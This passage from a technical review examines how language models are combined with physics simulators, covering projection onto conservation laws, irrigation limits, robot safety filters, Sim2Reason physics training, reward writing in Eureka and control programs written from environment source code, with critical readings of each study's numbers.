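Wang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the language model chose the objects and a program placed them at random without overlaps. In the other, the language model wrote the coordinates itself. The settle distance is the average distance objects move, apparently in metres, once a physics engine applies gravity.

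| Version | Match with the description (0 to 1) | Settle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0.415 | 0.004 |
| Language model alone | 0.592 | 0.154 |
| Full system | 0.704 | 0.003 |

Objects placed at random moved almost as little as those in the full system, so physical stability doesn't depend on the language model. Random placement also avoids stacking, which makes stability easy to achieve. The language model contributes a sensible arrangement, and its own coordinates matched the description better than random ones did.

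The full system's settle distance is low partly because it had already let the objects settle in a physics engine and kept the resulting positions. The language model alone had a high settle distance, but it is unclear how much of that movement came from overlapping objects, because Wang and colleagues state in one place that this version had a collision check and in another that it had none.

A scene can also pass the checks and still be wrong. In one case, two plastic bottles came from a single entry in the object library, and one ended up floating in the air. The engine presumably treated the pair as one solid object.

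### Projection onto a mass balance

Rejection is a poor way to enforce an equation, because predicted quantities almost never satisfy it exactly by chance. Suppose a plant separates 100 kilograms of material into three products, and a model predicts outputs of 40, 35 and 30 kilograms. These add up to 105. Projection looks for the corrected outputs $y_1, y_2, y_3$ that minimize

$$(y_1-40)^2 + (y_2-35)^2 + (y_3-30)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_1+y_2+y_3-100 = 0$$

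The three changes must add up to −5, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Each output therefore drops by 5/3, to 38.33, 33.33 and 28.33. The squared changes add up to 8.33, compared with 25 if all 5 kilograms were taken from one product.

In general, if $\hat y$ is the model's output and $g(y) = 0$ expresses the rules, projection solves

$$\min_y \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(y) = 0$$

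The result satisfies the mass balance but may still be wrong. Suppose the real outputs are 40, 35 and 25, so that only the third prediction was wrong. The projection makes the first two wrong as well, but the total squared error falls from 25 to 16.67. The reduction of 8.33 equals the squared size of the correction, by Pythagoras' theorem. Projection therefore never increases the total squared error if the rule is linear and the true values satisfy it.

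An output corrected to satisfy one physical rule can still break rules that the correction doesn't include. Suppose three predicted masses must total 100, and the correction subtracts the same amount from each. Predictions of 103, 1 and 1 become 101.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which total 100 but include negative masses. Predictions of 90, 5 and 5 already total 100, so the correction leaves them unchanged even if they are very wrong.

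For linear rules, a computer can often find the projection by solving one matrix equation. *SNAP-FM* (2026) points out that nonlinear conservation laws require an iterative search, which takes much more computation.

Projection can greatly improve accuracy over a long rollout. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) describes a network that predicts how a mixture of two substances separates. A projection at each step keeps the average composition fixed, and the predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.8 at the end of the rollout. When the network was instead trained with only a penalty for changing the average composition, the composition drifted and the predictions became much worse.

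### Keeping corrected samples realistic

The networks in most of this research generate physical fields, such as temperatures or waves, and are not language models. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Projecting a cleaned-up sample can damage it. For example, if a rule fixes the shape of a wave at one moment, the projection may change that moment but not the neighbouring ones, which creates a sudden jump. Projecting the noisy intermediate samples is also a problem, because the rule describes clean ones. Liang (2025) argues in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* that projecting them repeatedly can disrupt the process the network has learned.

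*Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) adjusts the noisy sample until the network's cleaned-up version of it satisfies the rule, then adds fresh noise and repeats. In a test on a chaotic wave equation, the rule fixed the sine of the wave's height at three moments. The method satisfied this rule, within a small tolerance, in 82.7% of samples, compared with 8.2% for the next best method. Its samples were also closer to the true wave, with an average error of 0.503, compared with 0.614 for the best alternative.

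On a simpler two-dimensional problem, 79.0% of the method's samples satisfied the rule, compared with 31.6% for the next best method. But the samples matched the correct distribution only about as well as those from two competing methods.

An approximate projection can fail to enforce even the listed rule, as it did in the remaining 17.3% of wave samples. Utkarsh and Cai (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, also correct intermediate samples and report that the final solution satisfies its constraints exactly. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's method needs a rule whose violation changes smoothly with the output, so it suits a conservation law but not a choice between brick types, for which rejection works better.

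### Limits on irrigation in Mímir

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, combine a simulator with a limit on actions to decide how much to irrigate a field each day. The simulator tracks the water stored around the roots, $S$, in millimetres:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + P_t + I_t - E_t - D_t$$

Here $P$ is rain, $I$ is irrigation, $E$ is the water that evaporates from soil and plants, and $D$ is drainage. A decision takes four steps:

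1. A language model with 14 billion parameters proposes an amount of water.
2. The simulator predicts the result, and the language model can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds.
3. A program simulates several amounts near the final proposal, as well as no irrigation and a full refill. It chooses the amount with the fewest predicted violations and, among those, the lowest cost.
4. The harness cuts the chosen amount to the most that the soil can still hold.

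If $C$ is the soil's capacity and $\hat P_{t+1}$ the rain expected to stay in the soil, the limit in the last step is

$$I_t^{\max} = \max\big(0,\; C - S_t - \hat P_{t+1}\big)$$

In one example, the soil held 19.7 millimetres of water, its capacity was 71.8 and no rain was due, so the limit on irrigation was 52.1. The language model first proposed 8 millimetres, then 4, then none. The limit allowed all three, so it did not affect the choice. If the soil had held 70 millimetres, the limit would have cut a proposal of 8 to 1.8. The feedback in this example was also doubtful, because the first revision followed a warning about drainage when, by the system's own equation, the soil was much too dry to drain.

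Liu and colleagues measured a seasonal control cost, a weighted sum of the water applied, the shortage of water in the soil, runoff and water lost below the roots. They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Part removed | Cost with it | Cost without it | Irrigation with it | Irrigation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 149.5 | 730.5 | 3.29 mm | 0.45 mm |
| Execution limits | 147.2 | 259.9 | – | about the same |
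| Revision after feedback | 109.1 | 180.5 | 2.47 mm | 3.19 mm |
| Notes from earlier seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 | 3.40 mm | 4.41 mm |

The simulation and the limits prevent different mistakes. Without the simulation, the system applied far too little water, probably because the damage from a dry day appears only later. The limits can't correct this because they always allow zero water. They prevent the occasional excessive amount, which is harmful but hardly affects the average.

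Only the two costs within a row are comparable, because Liu and colleagues tested each part on a different portion of the data. Even the complete system's cost varies from 103.0 to 149.5 across the rows. Removing the simulation added about 581 to the cost and removing the limits added about 113. This doesn't make the simulation five times as valuable, because the ratio could be quite different on another portion of the data with different weather.

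Liu and colleagues say that the limit can't guarantee enough water later if the forecast is wrong. They also don't claim that the system beats the best conventional optimizer.

### Safety filters and plan checks for robots

A robot controller can apply projection to its actions. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a safety layer for vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained to output robot movements. AEGIS changes each action only as much as needed to keep the robot within set safety bounds. With the controller π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot's hand could move but not rotate, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both.

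*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports similar tests with moving obstacles. A filter that protects several parts of the arm reduced the share of runs with collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%, while AEGIS reduced it to 35.7%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. Counting runs with collisions, task success was 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. This difference is not statistically significant, but the test couldn't rule out a change of more than three points.

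A filter also has to detect what it should avoid. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that used camera images and a rule stated in words reduced collisions, but on two tasks the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of runs.

Other systems check a whole plan before the robot moves. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) sends a robot arm only movements that it can reach and that pass a collision check. On the hardest pouring task, the arm succeeded in 60% of ten trials, compared with 10% for a fixed script, although the script did slightly better on the easiest task. In *Lang2Manip* (2025), a motion planner found a path in 92% of cases and the robot completed 85% of 20 trials. Most failures came from grasps the arm couldn't reach or positions the language model had chosen badly.

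Checks can also save time. *FARO* (2026) describes a quick test that discards impossible plans before a slower program works out the full motion. It rarely discarded a feasible plan from GPT-5.5, and it sped up the search in every task. The test ignores some of the forces and motion involved, so a plan that passes can still fail the slower calculation.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a plan check depends on complete rules and an accurate description of the scene. Someone may also move an object after the check, so robots still need limits on individual commands.

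Repairing a plan to satisfy the rules can also change what it achieves. In an example from *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wanted two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. Language models planned this at first, but after the harness reported a collision, they sometimes sent one truck after the other. The new plan was safe and the trucks could carry it out, and the harness accepted it because no rule required both trucks to move at the same time.

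## Training language models on simulator data

Plan checks and action limits have to run every time a robot moves. A simulator can instead run entirely before deployment, supplying examples or grading answers while a language model trains. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) similarly divides recent training methods for agents into those that use predictions only during training and those that keep the predictor in the finished agent.

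Using the trained model without the simulator saves time, and nobody has to describe each new scene to the simulator. The model can also attempt problems that the simulator doesn't cover, but its answers lack the simulator's exactness.

### Household chores and Python programs

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with training data collected from VirtualHome, a simulated household. A planner searched for ways to do chores such as setting the table, and simulated people wandered around moving objects at random. The researchers turned the recordings into four kinds of exercise: writing a plan, naming an activity, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object passed through.

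Training on a few narrow exercises can make a model forget other things. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the exercises} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before this training, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ estimates how much the model's ability to predict ordinary text depends on that weight. The penalty keeps important weights near their old values while letting the others change freely. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

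After training on simulator data, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, improved from 30.4% to 67.0% on counting and from 33.9 to 98.7 out of 100 on tracking objects. ChatGPT scored 59.5 on tracking at the time. GPT-J's predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse.

However, most skills improved only when the training included exercises for them. When Xiang and colleagues trained a smaller model on three other exercises from the same household but left out object tracking, it scored 29.9 on tracking, compared with 30.8 before any training and 85.9 with the tracking exercise included. Counting was an exception, improving even without counting exercises.

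Computer programs are another source of exact training data. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It learned to predict what code does from recordings of more than 120 million Python functions. Despite its name, it isn't a simulator written as code. The state is the list of a function's variables, and each executed line is an action. For example, if a function starts with $y = 1$ and adds $y \times i$ to $y$ for $i = 0$, 1 and 2, the model has to write out that $y$ becomes 1, then 2, then 6.

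To measure what the recordings contributed, the team trained smaller models with and without them. The recordings raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but success at fixing bugs in real software hardly changed (18.6% without them, 18.4% with them). Bug-fixing success rose to 22.1% when the team added recordings of agents working on software. Those recordings contain both actions and their results, so the improvement may come from imitating good actions as well as from predicting their results.

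### Sim2Reason: physics questions from random scenes

Sim2Reason, a system from 2026, applies the same idea to mechanics. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, generate questions in four steps:

1. A program picks parts such as blocks, pulleys, springs and slopes, and joins them at permitted points. It writes a MuJoCo scene file and a matching description in English.
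2. MuJoCo runs the scene and records positions, speeds, forces and energies. A sudden spike in acceleration often means that something unplanned has happened, such as a block hitting a pulley, so the program discards the recording from that point on.
3. The program picks an object, a quantity and a time, and turns them into a question.
4. A filter removes questions that a model could answer correctly by oversimplifying the scene.

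There are three types of question. A numeric question asks for a result, such as a block's velocity after 3 seconds. A reverse question gives the result and asks for a hidden property, such as the block's mass. A symbolic question replaces the numbers with letters and asks for a formula. The main training runs used only numeric questions.

The language model then learns by reinforcement learning, and an answer earns a reward if its final number is within 5% of MuJoCo's. The tolerance allows for the engine's own numerical errors. (A simulation as coarse as the first one of the falling ball would still deny a reward to the correct answer, because it was off by about 10%.)

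Training compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards $R$ of all the model's answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the system draws another question.

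### A question with a shortcut

Prabhudesai and colleagues illustrate the filter with a problem about a block on a movable wedge. A weak model may treat the block and wedge as one solid object and still get the right numerical answer.

Some numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a wedge of 4 kilograms stands on a smooth floor and a block of 1 kilogram lies on its frictionless 45-degree slope. Someone pushes the wedge's vertical back with a force of 49.05 newtons. How fast does the wedge accelerate? A model that ignores the slope divides the force by the total mass:

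$$a = \frac{49.05}{4 + 1} = 9.81 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

This is correct, but only because this particular force keeps the block from sliding. With a force $F$, the equations for the two moving bodies give

$$a = \frac{F - 4.905}{4.5}$$

At 20 newtons, the true acceleration is 3.35 and the shortcut gives 4.00, which is 19% too high.

The filter detects such cases by running altered copies of the scene, some with one part removed and others with moving parts glued together. If any copy gives the same answer as the original, the filter drops the question. It would drop the question with 49.05 newtons and keep the one with 20. About 15% of the generated questions fail this test.

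Filtering them out made a large difference to the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Its score on Olympiad problems rose from 5.7% to 13.2% with the filter, but only to 7.1% without it. Training on symbolic questions raised the same model's score to 7.5%, while training on reverse questions left it almost unchanged at 5.8%.

### Results on Olympiad problems

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 6,400 questions each and the newer Qwen3-30B on about half as many, using no real exam questions. They then tested all five models on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

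| Model | Simulated questions, before | After | Olympiad problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 4.8% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.7% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.0% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 8.9% | 21.9% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 14.8% | 17.4% | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The Olympiad gains range from 4.3 to 7.5 points, although the abstract gives them as 5 to 10. The test has only 77 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about three more problems solved, and no single model's gain is convincing. But all five models improved. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all five would rise about 3% of the time.

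Reinforcement learning also mattered. When the 32-billion-parameter model was instead trained to imitate 200,000 worked answers from stronger models, its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. Prabhudesai and colleagues suspect that imitation changed the model too much and made it lose some of its general reasoning ability.

### Better physics or better reasoning?

The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on other tests, including two of pure mathematics.

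| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam, mechanics questions) | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| PHYSICS (textbook problems, mechanics) | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| OlympiadBench (science olympiads) | 41.4% | 44.5% |
| MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.8% | 12.5% |

The AIME gain is tiny, at four more correct answers in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems). The 4.4-point gain on MATH 500 is harder to dismiss, because it is larger than the gains on PHYSICS and OlympiadBench. MATH 500 requires no physics, so the training must have improved something more general, such as careful arithmetic or working through a problem at length. Qwen3-30B's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose during training, which fits this explanation.

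Training Qwen2.5-32B on simulated physics helped no more than training it on mathematics. Two versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad set, and the version trained on simulated physics scored 25.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that Sim2Reason beats both mathematics-trained models, but they use the 40.0% score of Qwen3-30B, a different model that already scored 35.6% before training on simulated physics.

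The smallest model is better evidence for a gain in physics. It reached 10.0% after training on 17,000 mathematics problems and 13.2% after training on simulated scenes. Training on mathematics alone therefore produced more than half of the gain, and the remaining 3.2 points amount to about two and a half problems. The effect of the filter also suggests that the content of the scenes matters, because shortcut questions should be nearly as good for practising arithmetic.

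Individual answers show both kinds of improvement. In one Olympiad problem, a satellite circles the Earth at speed $v_0$, and its engine suddenly adds a speed of $\beta v_0$ directed towards the Earth. How large must $\beta$ be for the satellite to escape? The escape speed is $\sqrt{2}\,v_0$, and the added speed is at right angles to the satellite's motion, so the two combine by Pythagoras' theorem:

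$$v_0^2 + \beta^2 v_0^2 \ge 2v_0^2, \qquad \text{so } \beta \ge 1$$

Before training, the model subtracted one speed from the other and answered 0.41, but after training it combined them correctly. Training also corrected a factor-of-ten error in a problem about a comet's orbit, for which the model had already chosen the right law.

These examples can't show how often each kind of improvement occurs. Prabhudesai and colleagues also didn't use a test such as the inductive bias probe, which could indicate whether the trained model's guesses about new problems depend on the physical state.

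A reward for the final number also doesn't measure whether a model set the problem up correctly. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a ball rolls along a horizontal rail and then down an arc into an electric field. A language model wrongly gave the two ends of the rail different heights and calculated a negative value for the square of a speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

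One training method makes the model state the objects, laws and assumptions before it solves a problem, and rewards it for matching a reference description. A program then translates the solution into code and tests, for example, whether energy is conserved and whether the answer changes in the right direction when an input changes. All of this happens only in training. Scores rose on two sets of physics problems, by up to 12.2 points on PhysReason and up to 5.2 on PHYSICS. The models also improved on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, so the gains were not limited to physics even though the reward was aimed at physical assumptions.

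### The failed attempt to use the simulator as a tool

Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried to let language models use the simulator directly. They report that this failed because the models often wrote simulation code that didn't run or got the physics wrong. They don't name the models or give success rates, so we can't compare giving a model the simulator with training it on the simulator's output.

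A small later test suggests that the format was part of the problem and that a model may do better with a simpler interface to the simulator. A language-model agent had to build scenes for three exam questions that the system didn't yet cover. It succeeded on one when it wrote MuJoCo files directly, and on all three, after minor corrections, when it used Sim2Reason's simpler language of ready-made parts.

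Training can make a model useful on problems its simulator can't handle, an advantage that a better interface wouldn't provide. For example, one exam problem involves a rocket leaving a planet near a star. Sim2Reason's scenes include rockets and planets, but this combination would need new code. The 32-billion-parameter model failed the problem in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards, though this is only one problem.

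### Many small worlds and corrupted labels

Sim2Reason varies the scenes but keeps the same laws of physics, while Schwoebel and colleagues varied the rules. They used OpenWorld, the software behind the exact 20-step rollouts, to generate small worlds whose programs supply the correct answers.

In their main test, Schwoebel and colleagues trained language models on 60 medical specialties and tested them on 20 others. Each specialty is a separate world with its own diseases and symptoms. A program picks a disease without revealing it and produces symptoms, and the model has to name the disease. The prompt lists the typical symptoms of every disease, so the model must learn to apply given rules rather than discover them.

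Training raised the score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 37%, only slightly better than the 34% achievable by guessing without the symptoms, to 66%. A model with 32 billion parameters went from 78% to 81%, which is within the noise. A solver that applies the rules perfectly scores 86%, so the larger model had little room to improve, and the test can't show whether such training would help it on harder tasks.

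Schwoebel and colleagues tested whether correct diagnoses mattered by training a model on a harder set of 256 specialties and replacing some or all of the diagnoses with plausible wrong ones. Accuracy on new specialties fell from 35% when every diagnosis was correct to 19% when every diagnosis was wrong. Guessing without the symptoms gives an accuracy of 23%.

The gap was larger on List Functions, a set of puzzles written by people. Each puzzle shows how a hidden rule changes lists of numbers, and the model has to apply the rule to a new list. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 40% of 60 new puzzles after training on 128 others, while a copy trained on the same 128 puzzles with random answers solved 6%.

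Both models had the same prompts and the same amount of training, so the 34-point difference between them comes from whether the answers were correct, not from practice with the format. Some of that difference, though, may be harm from the wrong labels, as in the medical test, rather than a gain from the correct ones. The natural baseline is the untrained model, but it scored 0% here because it wrote explanations where the test required a bare list. In another of the study's experiments with List Functions, the untrained model scored 35%, which would make the gain about 5 points.

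The worlds also had to resemble each other for training in some to help in others. Training on 21 classic algorithms, such as sorting methods, didn't help with 8 others, although the model was so weak at these that a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Training on a programming problem's solutions in four languages hardly changed the success rate in a fifth language. The rate went from 28% to 30% with one model and from 29% to 27% with another.

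### Wrong predictions and better agents

In Schwoebel and colleagues' tests, the model trains on the same kind of answer it must later give, so wrong labels are almost certain to hurt its performance. The situation is different for agents that train to predict what happens next but are judged on their actions. *EnvRL* (2026), for example, also trains an agent to predict the next state and to work out which action caused a change.

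*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tests whether the predictions have to be right to help an agent act. It uses the mismatched examples described in the introduction and a reward decided by coin flips. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, the text-based household, when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved per attempt |
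|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| Predicting the true next state | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Predicting a mismatched state | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on coin flips gained 19 points, compared with 26 for training on true states. The untrained agent spent a quarter of its steps going in circles, while the agent trained on coin flips spent only 2%. Much of the improvement evidently came from breaking such habits, which doesn't require information about the household. When the agents had to write actions without a list to choose from, training on true states gave the worst result of the three, at 9.0% compared with over 14% for each of the others.

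Correct predictions may still be useful. The same study cites a 2025 Rubik's cube experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training. The choice of what to predict may also matter. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent first writes down which facts could change its next action, then trains on those facts. In tests on four environments, this was the only prediction-based preparation that beat plain imitation in every setting.

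### Simulator states as input to a language model

Grounded-Physics LM, from Pokora and Zhao's *Grounded Physics Representations Enable Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, connects a language model to a network trained on simulations. Pokora and Zhao first trained this network, PhysicsFormer, on about 44,400 simulated episodes, mainly to predict the next state. PhysicsFormer describes each object by 35 numbers, including position, velocity, mass and friction. A small adapter turns its output into 64 artificial tokens, which go in front of the question. DistilGPT-2, a language model with only 82 million parameters, then chooses an answer. No simulator runs when the system answers a question, but the system still needs the state of the scene, which Pokora and Zhao took from the test's annotations.

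They tested it on multiple-choice questions about CLEVRER's colliding objects, giving each system the state at a single moment. It scored 69.2%, ahead of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (62.5%) and GPT-4o (59.4%). On questions about what happens next, it scored 63.4% and GPT-4o scored 23.7%.

The comparison is uneven because the small system had trained on about 19,000 CLEVRER questions and the other models on none. Two ablations help to separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the physics:

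| Input besides the question | All questions | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The encoded state | 69.2% | 63.4% |
| Artificial tokens set to zero | 65.6% | 55.7% |
| The encoding of a state made up of zeros | 7.2% | 1.9% |

The last row shows that the model uses the encoded state, but not how much the state helps. The 7.2% score is far below the 25% or more that guessing would give, so the false state must have misled the model. The row therefore doesn't support Pokora and Zhao's conclusion that the physics contributes 62 points.

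The second row is more informative. Without scene information, DistilGPT-2 still scored 65.6%, more than any of the large models that had the scene's details. Pokora and Zhao suggest that training had already moved most of the physics into the language model's weights. Those weights could contain regularities, such as which events are common in CLEVRER, but not the positions of objects in a new scene. Providing the state added 3.6 points overall and 7.7 on questions about what happens next. These gains may be too high, because the language model was trained with the artificial tokens. A copy trained on the same questions without them might have done better from the text alone.

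## Comparisons with systems that use no language model

Most experiments so far compare hybrid systems against a language model alone. But at least three older methods can use a simulator without a language model, so someone who already has a working simulator needs to know what a language model adds.

The first comparison is with reinforcement learning inside the simulator, which trains a policy over many thousands or millions of simulated steps. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what the agent observes. Some versions also learn a world model and train the policy inside it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), for example, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model and then moved it back to the real game.

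Classical search and optimization need no training, but they start from scratch on each problem. They include the tree search used in the board games and the optimizers that came within a few points of LLMPhy on TraySim. A neural network trained on recorded or simulated motion can answer questions directly and quickly, but it needs training for each new kind of problem.

### Eureka and the writing of rewards

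Reinforcement learning depends on a reward function, which scores each moment of an attempt. A bare "1 for success, 0 otherwise" gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, so experts add partial credit by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the code that defines the environment's state, and writes 16 reward functions.
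2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one in a fast physics simulator.
3. A separate program scores each policy by how well it does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

One of its rewards for turning an object in a robot hand was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{spin}}$$

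where the first term rewards the right orientation, the second rewards keeping a fingertip close, and the third penalises spinning the object too fast. GPT-4 never moved a finger itself. Reinforcement learning still produced all the control.

In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other). The tasks covered ten kinds of robot, and the average normalized improvement was 52%. The headline figure is described as the share of tasks where Eureka beat the experts, but it is also 83%, the same as 24 of 29, so it seems to include ties.

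The comparison was biased in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Eureka, however, could try 400 reward functions per task over five separate searches of five rounds each, and it chose among them using the same measure that decided the final result. Ma and colleagues also trained policies on that measure alone, but they did not test a search of equal size without a language model. They did show that the feedback mattered, because the average result on one of the benchmarks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the task score.

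Later systems mostly changed how they search for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges reward functions in a tree and develops the promising branches, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards. *RDA* (2026) analyses the trained robot's visible mistakes, whereas Eureka received only numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a successor that uses ordinary algorithms for some of the work. It produces a quarter of its candidates by copying a piece of one reward into another, without calling the language model, and it sets the numbers in the rewards with a statistical fit. Another successor also searches over what the robot observes.

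All of these methods use reinforcement learning. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces it with a language model that rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt. This requires far fewer resources, but according to the paper, peak performance will probably be lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

### Control programs written from source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested direct program-writing on a larger scale. The "world model" in the title is the environment's source code, which defines what each action does and what earns a reward.

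The coding agent was Codex running GPT-6 Astra. It read the code, wrote a control program, then tested and revised it, with up to 1,600 attempts per task. It was not allowed to train neural networks. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the policies it was compared with.

The 16 tasks of this kind were four StarCraft battles, four coordination games, four grid mazes, and four control problems in a two-dimensional physics engine. The table shows six of them, with averages over three runs. "Steps" is the number of actions a method took in the environment before first reaching a set target, including actions in failed attempts.

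| Task | Reinforcement learning | Program, no source code | Program, with source code | Steps, reinforcement learning | Steps, program with source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% | 490,910 | 27,413 (two of three runs) |
| StarCraft, "corridor" map | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% | never | 47,744 |
| Maze with a key and a locked door | 0% | 100% | 100% | never | 1,789 |
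| Landing a spacecraft, no wind (score) | 228 | 291 | 290 | 2,133,333 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker, normal course (score) | 209 | 236 | 296 | 633,333 | 529,773 |
| Two-legged walker, hard course (score) | −96 | −28 | −13 | 666,667 | 59,193 |

The programs written with the source code beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of the 16 tasks. Methods that learn a world model beat the programs on four tasks, including both walker tasks, but needed far more steps on most of the 16. In the maze with the key, the best of these methods took 400,000 steps.

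Some of the baselines were weak. The method that scored 0% in that maze does poorly on tasks that require remembering earlier views, which the programs could store. On the hard walking course, Zhang and colleagues set the target score at −99, the level of the worst reinforcement-learning run, so reaching it quickly isn't much of an achievement.

The programs consist of readable rules. In one StarCraft battle, a ranged unit retreats if an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 just after it has fired. The close-combat units rank targets by the same formula, so they attack the same enemy without communicating. Over the four battles, 35% of the program's units died, compared with 84% under reinforcement learning.

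For the walker, the agent saw the robot fall forward and lowered a speed threshold in its rules from 0.29 to 0.22. The robot then stayed upright. The walker's public source file contains a simple hand-written walking routine that also uses a threshold of 0.29, so the agent may have started from that routine instead of working out a gait from the physics.

### What the source code changed

Zhang and colleagues repeated all 16 tasks without the source code. The agent received a description of each task and its controls and could still test its programs. Average scores were higher with the code on eight tasks, lower on three and tied on five. Even without the code, the programs beat standard reinforcement learning on the same 15 tasks. Most of the advantage on these tasks therefore came from having a language model write and test programs, rather than from reading the rules in the source code.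 But these are well-known public benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra had probably seen much of their code in training, so it may have known the rules even without the files.

The code did help in a maze of four rooms, where it specifies that each inner wall has exactly one opening. Once a program has found the opening, it can treat the rest of the wall as solid without checking. Programs written with and without this knowledge always reached the goal, but those written with it needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for the others.

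The source code mattered much more when the agent couldn't experiment. In a second set of tests, the agent had only recorded data and the code, while the competing methods learned from the recordings alone. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Recorded data | Best learning method | Program with source code |
|---|---|---|
| A point steered through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
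| A four-legged robot in a maze | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| A robot arm in a kitchen | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running and hopping robots | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| A robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

On the harder of the two kitchen datasets, the program's score fell from 96.2 to 40.9 when the agent had no source code. Imitating the recordings scored 52.5. The recordings show that the robot made progress, but not which object it had finished with. The code defines when the kettle or the burner counts as done, so the agent could use it to sort the recorded movements by object.

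In the maze with the steered point, the agent wrote a small simulator. It fitted a rule for how the point's velocity changes and calculated that slowing from 5 to 0.25 units per second takes about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance. It then wrote a controller that brakes before turns and compared nine versions in the simulator. That controller scored 240. As in Asking the World, the language model chose the form of the model, and its parameters came from an ordinary fit.

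The programs did worse than the best learning methods on the legged robots and the robot hand, which need precise continuous control. One program for a walking robot was better than a simpler version at reproducing the actions that had led to high rewards in the recordings. But when the program controlled the robot, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 attempts.

Transfer to changed conditions was also mixed. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the marines' sight from 9 units to 5, the program's win rate fell from 85% to 4%. The agent could revise the program once without testing it, and the revised program won 2% of battles. Reinforcement learning won 95% at that range. A similar revision restored the success rate to 100% in every changed obstacle maze, but the revised program never won a battle of 27 marines against 30.

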